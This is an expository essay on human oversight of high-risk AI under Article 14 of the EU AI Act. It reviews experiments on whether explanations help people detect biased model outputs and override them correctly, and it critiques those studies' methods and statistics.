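Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Such systems include those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must enable the people who oversee a system to:

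- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output too much
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The article doesn't prescribe any kind of explanation, and the only bias it mentions is the supervisor's own tendency to trust a system too much. It doesn't cover the opposite error of rejecting sound outputs. Its most concrete rule requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, though policing and border control can be exempted.

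As of December 2026, none of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amending law published in July 2026 postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late.

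### Four steps from an explanation to a correct override

Suppose assessor C gives a candidate a 2 out of bias against the candidate's school, and the supervisor sees the attributions 1, 1 and −1. To correct the result, the supervisor has to do four things:

1. *See the signal*: notice that C's score pulled the mean down.
2. *Read it as bias*: conclude that C was unfair, and did not just honestly disagree.
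3. *Override the output*: change the decision, even if that takes extra work or displeases an employer.
4. *Override only when right*: leave the output alone when C's low score was honest.

A study that measures only final decisions can't show at which step people failed. If the researchers tell participants that a model is biased, the study tests only whether participants override it in the right cases. The small studies of planted cues and toxic comments, in which people rated models or predictions, mainly tested whether people noticed the signal and interpreted it as bias.

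### A trial with 457 clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues published the trial *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. They used each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray to assess whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Accuracy was the share of these assessments that were correct, according to The Hospitalist.

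Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with a model's ratings. In three of the six, the model was reasonably accurate, and in the other three, the researchers used one they had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

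The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the ratings and 226 to also see a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change in accuracy with AI, in percentage points.

| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings and heatmap |
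|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not statistically significant. The heatmaps therefore almost certainly didn't undo the whole loss of 11.3 points, but they could have undone more than half of it.

Sarah Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand what an explanation communicates. In the pneumonia example, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, realise that low bone density indicates age, and infer that the model was treating age as evidence of pneumonia. The trial measured only the final diagnoses, so it doesn't show which step failed. Some clinicians may have completed all three steps and still let the rating influence them.

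Later evidence from medical imaging also suggests that heatmaps add little. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias in their methods. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but the further rise to 88.5% with the heatmap was not significant. This experiment tested whether heatmaps add to helpful predictions, so it doesn't replicate the part of Jabbour and colleagues' trial that used biased models.

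### Seeing the signal and reading it as bias

Some people never interpret the explanations they are given. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a study of decision support in which the researchers had assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail. Their data showed that this was wrong.

An explanation can also draw attention away from the bias. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8% of the time.

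The researchers showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates, in one of three versions. The shortest gave the candidate's profile and described where the model came from. The second added accuracy statistics. The third also showed how the candidate compared with others on each characteristic, and gave the exam results of three similar candidates. Everything shown was accurate, but they deliberately left out any measure of which characteristics the model used.

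People who saw the longest version agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also reported trusting the model more than people who saw the shortest version did. Of the 28 participants who saw the shortest version, 12 raised a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so with the other two versions. Those who raised a problem rarely knew what it was, since only three of all 83 participants partly identified what drove the predictions and none fully identified it.

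Correll and colleagues attribute the extra trust to the amount of information, but the kind of information changed too, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show that people would miss the bias if a faithful attribution listed race and gender.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed people attributions that included a protected characteristic. Their 818 participants, mostly without expertise in machine learning, looked at seven decisions by a model that recommends loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. Two of the applicants differed only in sex, and the model approved one and refused the other.

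In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six displays. All six used the same ranking of characteristics and the same contribution values, so differences in the scores come from how the information was presented. The table gives average scores for understanding the model's decisions, thinking the model was biased, and trusting it.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
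|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall chart | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force chart (a single divided bar) | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Curves showing the effect of changing one characteristic | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28). A statistical analysis suggested that this was because they saw more bias. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 points more perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias was associated with 2.35 points less trust. Multiplying these gives 0.63 points less trust for each extra point of comprehension. Comprehension had no other significant effect on trust.

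Three follow-up experiments tested cause and effect by changing one thing at a time. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Change | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Add explicit numbers to the curves | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the unfair model with a fair one | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Keep the unfair model but use a display that makes its bias less apparent | −0.27 | +0.20 |

A less revealing display therefore reduced perceived bias almost as much as removing the bias did. Removing the bias had a surprisingly small effect, given that the unfair model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. If the scores followed a bell curve, a person who saw the unfair model would report more bias than a person who saw the fair one only about 59% of the time.

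Agreement with the outcome affected perceived bias much more than the display did. Participants who expected the model to give them a loan, or thought it would rightly refuse them one, perceived about one standard deviation less bias. A supervisor who already agrees with an output may likewise be slow to notice its flaws.

The experiments tested whether participants noticed a signal and interpreted it as bias, under conditions that made both easier. After every decision, the survey asked whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, and "sex" was one of only five labels on the display. Some participants called even the fair model discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs. An assessor's bias against a school would not be labelled this way. Kaufman and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and never asked participants to decide on a loan, so their results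 don't show whether people would override the model.

### Overriding a model known to be biased

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), came close to removing the first two obstacles. They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two real people, deciding either whom to hire for an arithmetic task or whom to lend money to. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had an AI that used gender and nationality.

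The researchers told the last group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed an overall grade and a LIME-based grade for each of six characteristics. In one example, a man got two plus signs for his gender and a woman got two minus signs, which was a very clear signal of possible discrimination.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory AI. The discriminatory AI also shifted choices against Italians.

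Participants often overrode both AIs, but their overrides did not correct the discrimination. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

They also had a financial reason to accept it. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. In later interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Someone can therefore recognise a bias and still not override it, and a better explanation would not change that.

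The experiment can't show whether the grades helped, because everyone who had an AI saw them. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, nevertheless concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This conclusion bears directly on Article 14.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was by ethnicity and which characteristics caused the bias.

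No real model produced the recommendations or the charts. The researchers balanced the recommendations to be right half the time for every group and generated the charts with random numbers. This gave them control over what people saw but left no bias to detect, so the study tests how people behave when a chart presents an AI as biased.

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. For each participant, they measured the gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, ignoring which group did better. The average gap shrank from one condition to the next, but the number of decisions also doubled each time. One extra mistake about either group creates a gap of 25 percentage points when each group has four candidates, but only about 6 points when each has 16.

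The last column below gives the average gap, in percentage points, that unbiased participants would produce if each decision had an independent 60% chance of being correct. Accuracy was close to 60% in all three conditions.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 26.7 |
| Recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19.2 |
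| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 13.7 |

Chance alone would produce a fall of 13 points, most of the 15.5-point improvement by race and nearly all of the 13.5-point improvement by sex. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and reported that the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

The study also reports that the average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the charts. The 45% is a doubtful baseline. Half of the candidates had reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials taken together must have been correct. The average is probably lower because of how the researchers averaged over participants who had denied parole only a few times.

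The most relevant result for supervisors is how often participants followed the AI, because that percentage doesn't fall merely because there are more decisions. Participants agreed with 58.9% of recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it, which was not a significant difference. Daish and colleagues don't report whether participants agreed less often when the chart showed high bias than when it showed low bias. That comparison would have tested overriding more directly.

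When asked, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, so some may not have understood the chart well enough to act on it. They also rated the system as harder to use with the chart.

### Overriding only when the output is wrong

A supervisor who rejects every output will catch every biased one, so the number of biased outputs caught is a poor measure of skill. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, separates skill from willingness to object. If $H$ is the share of wrong outputs that a supervisor overrides and $F$ is the share of right ones, then

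$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the supervisor tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion $c$ measures how much evidence the supervisor requires before objecting.

Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are biased. A supervisor who overrides 50% of the biased outputs and 10% of the sound ones corrects 5 and spoils 9. If a warning makes the same supervisor more suspicious without improving $d'$, the rates might rise to 80% and 33%. The supervisor then corrects 8 outputs but spoils about 30. An explanation that only makes people distrust a system could therefore do more harm than good.

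*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used these measures to compare an AI that recommends an answer with one that helps people examine possible answers without recommending any. Recommendations shifted people's criterion but did not improve their sensitivity. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. Overall performance was the same with both kinds of AI, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift.

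*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) found that some participants who detected a model's systematic errors then relied on it too little. The model had class imbalance, with many more training examples of one outcome than of another. The biased model affected how well people used correct advice more than how well they resisted wrong advice.

In the hiring and lending experiment, participants' own preferences for a gender or nationality influenced their choices as strongly with AI as without it. Some overrode the fair AI to choose the kind of applicant they preferred. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without such feedback, supervisors have little chance of learning which overrides were justified.

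### Supervising a system that merges reports

No known trial has asked people to supervise a system that merges several reports or documents, one of which is biased. The hiring and lending experiment is the closest, because participants saw six graded inputs and a combined result. But those inputs were facts about an applicant, and the discrimination came from the weight the AI gave them. The models in the law-exam and loan experiments also treated people unfairly on the basis of accurate information, so the fault in all of these experiments was in how the model combined its inputs.

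Viewed another way, the clinical trial is closer to upstream bias, because the clinicians were themselves combining several inputs, including the biased model's rating. They could compare the rating with the symptoms, laboratory results and X-ray, and it still lowered their accuracy. However, the heatmap explained only how the model had produced its rating. The clinicians had no information about how much the rating affected the final diagnosis, which an attribution for an aggregator would show.

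A trial of merged reports would have to include honest disagreement as well as bias. If the outlying report were always the biased one, participants could do well by distrusting whichever report disagreed with the rest, but that method fails when the only honest assessor is the one who disagrees. The trial would also need a group that could read the reports but saw no attributions, because ten short reports may take only a few minutes to read, and their wording might reveal a bias that the attributions can't.
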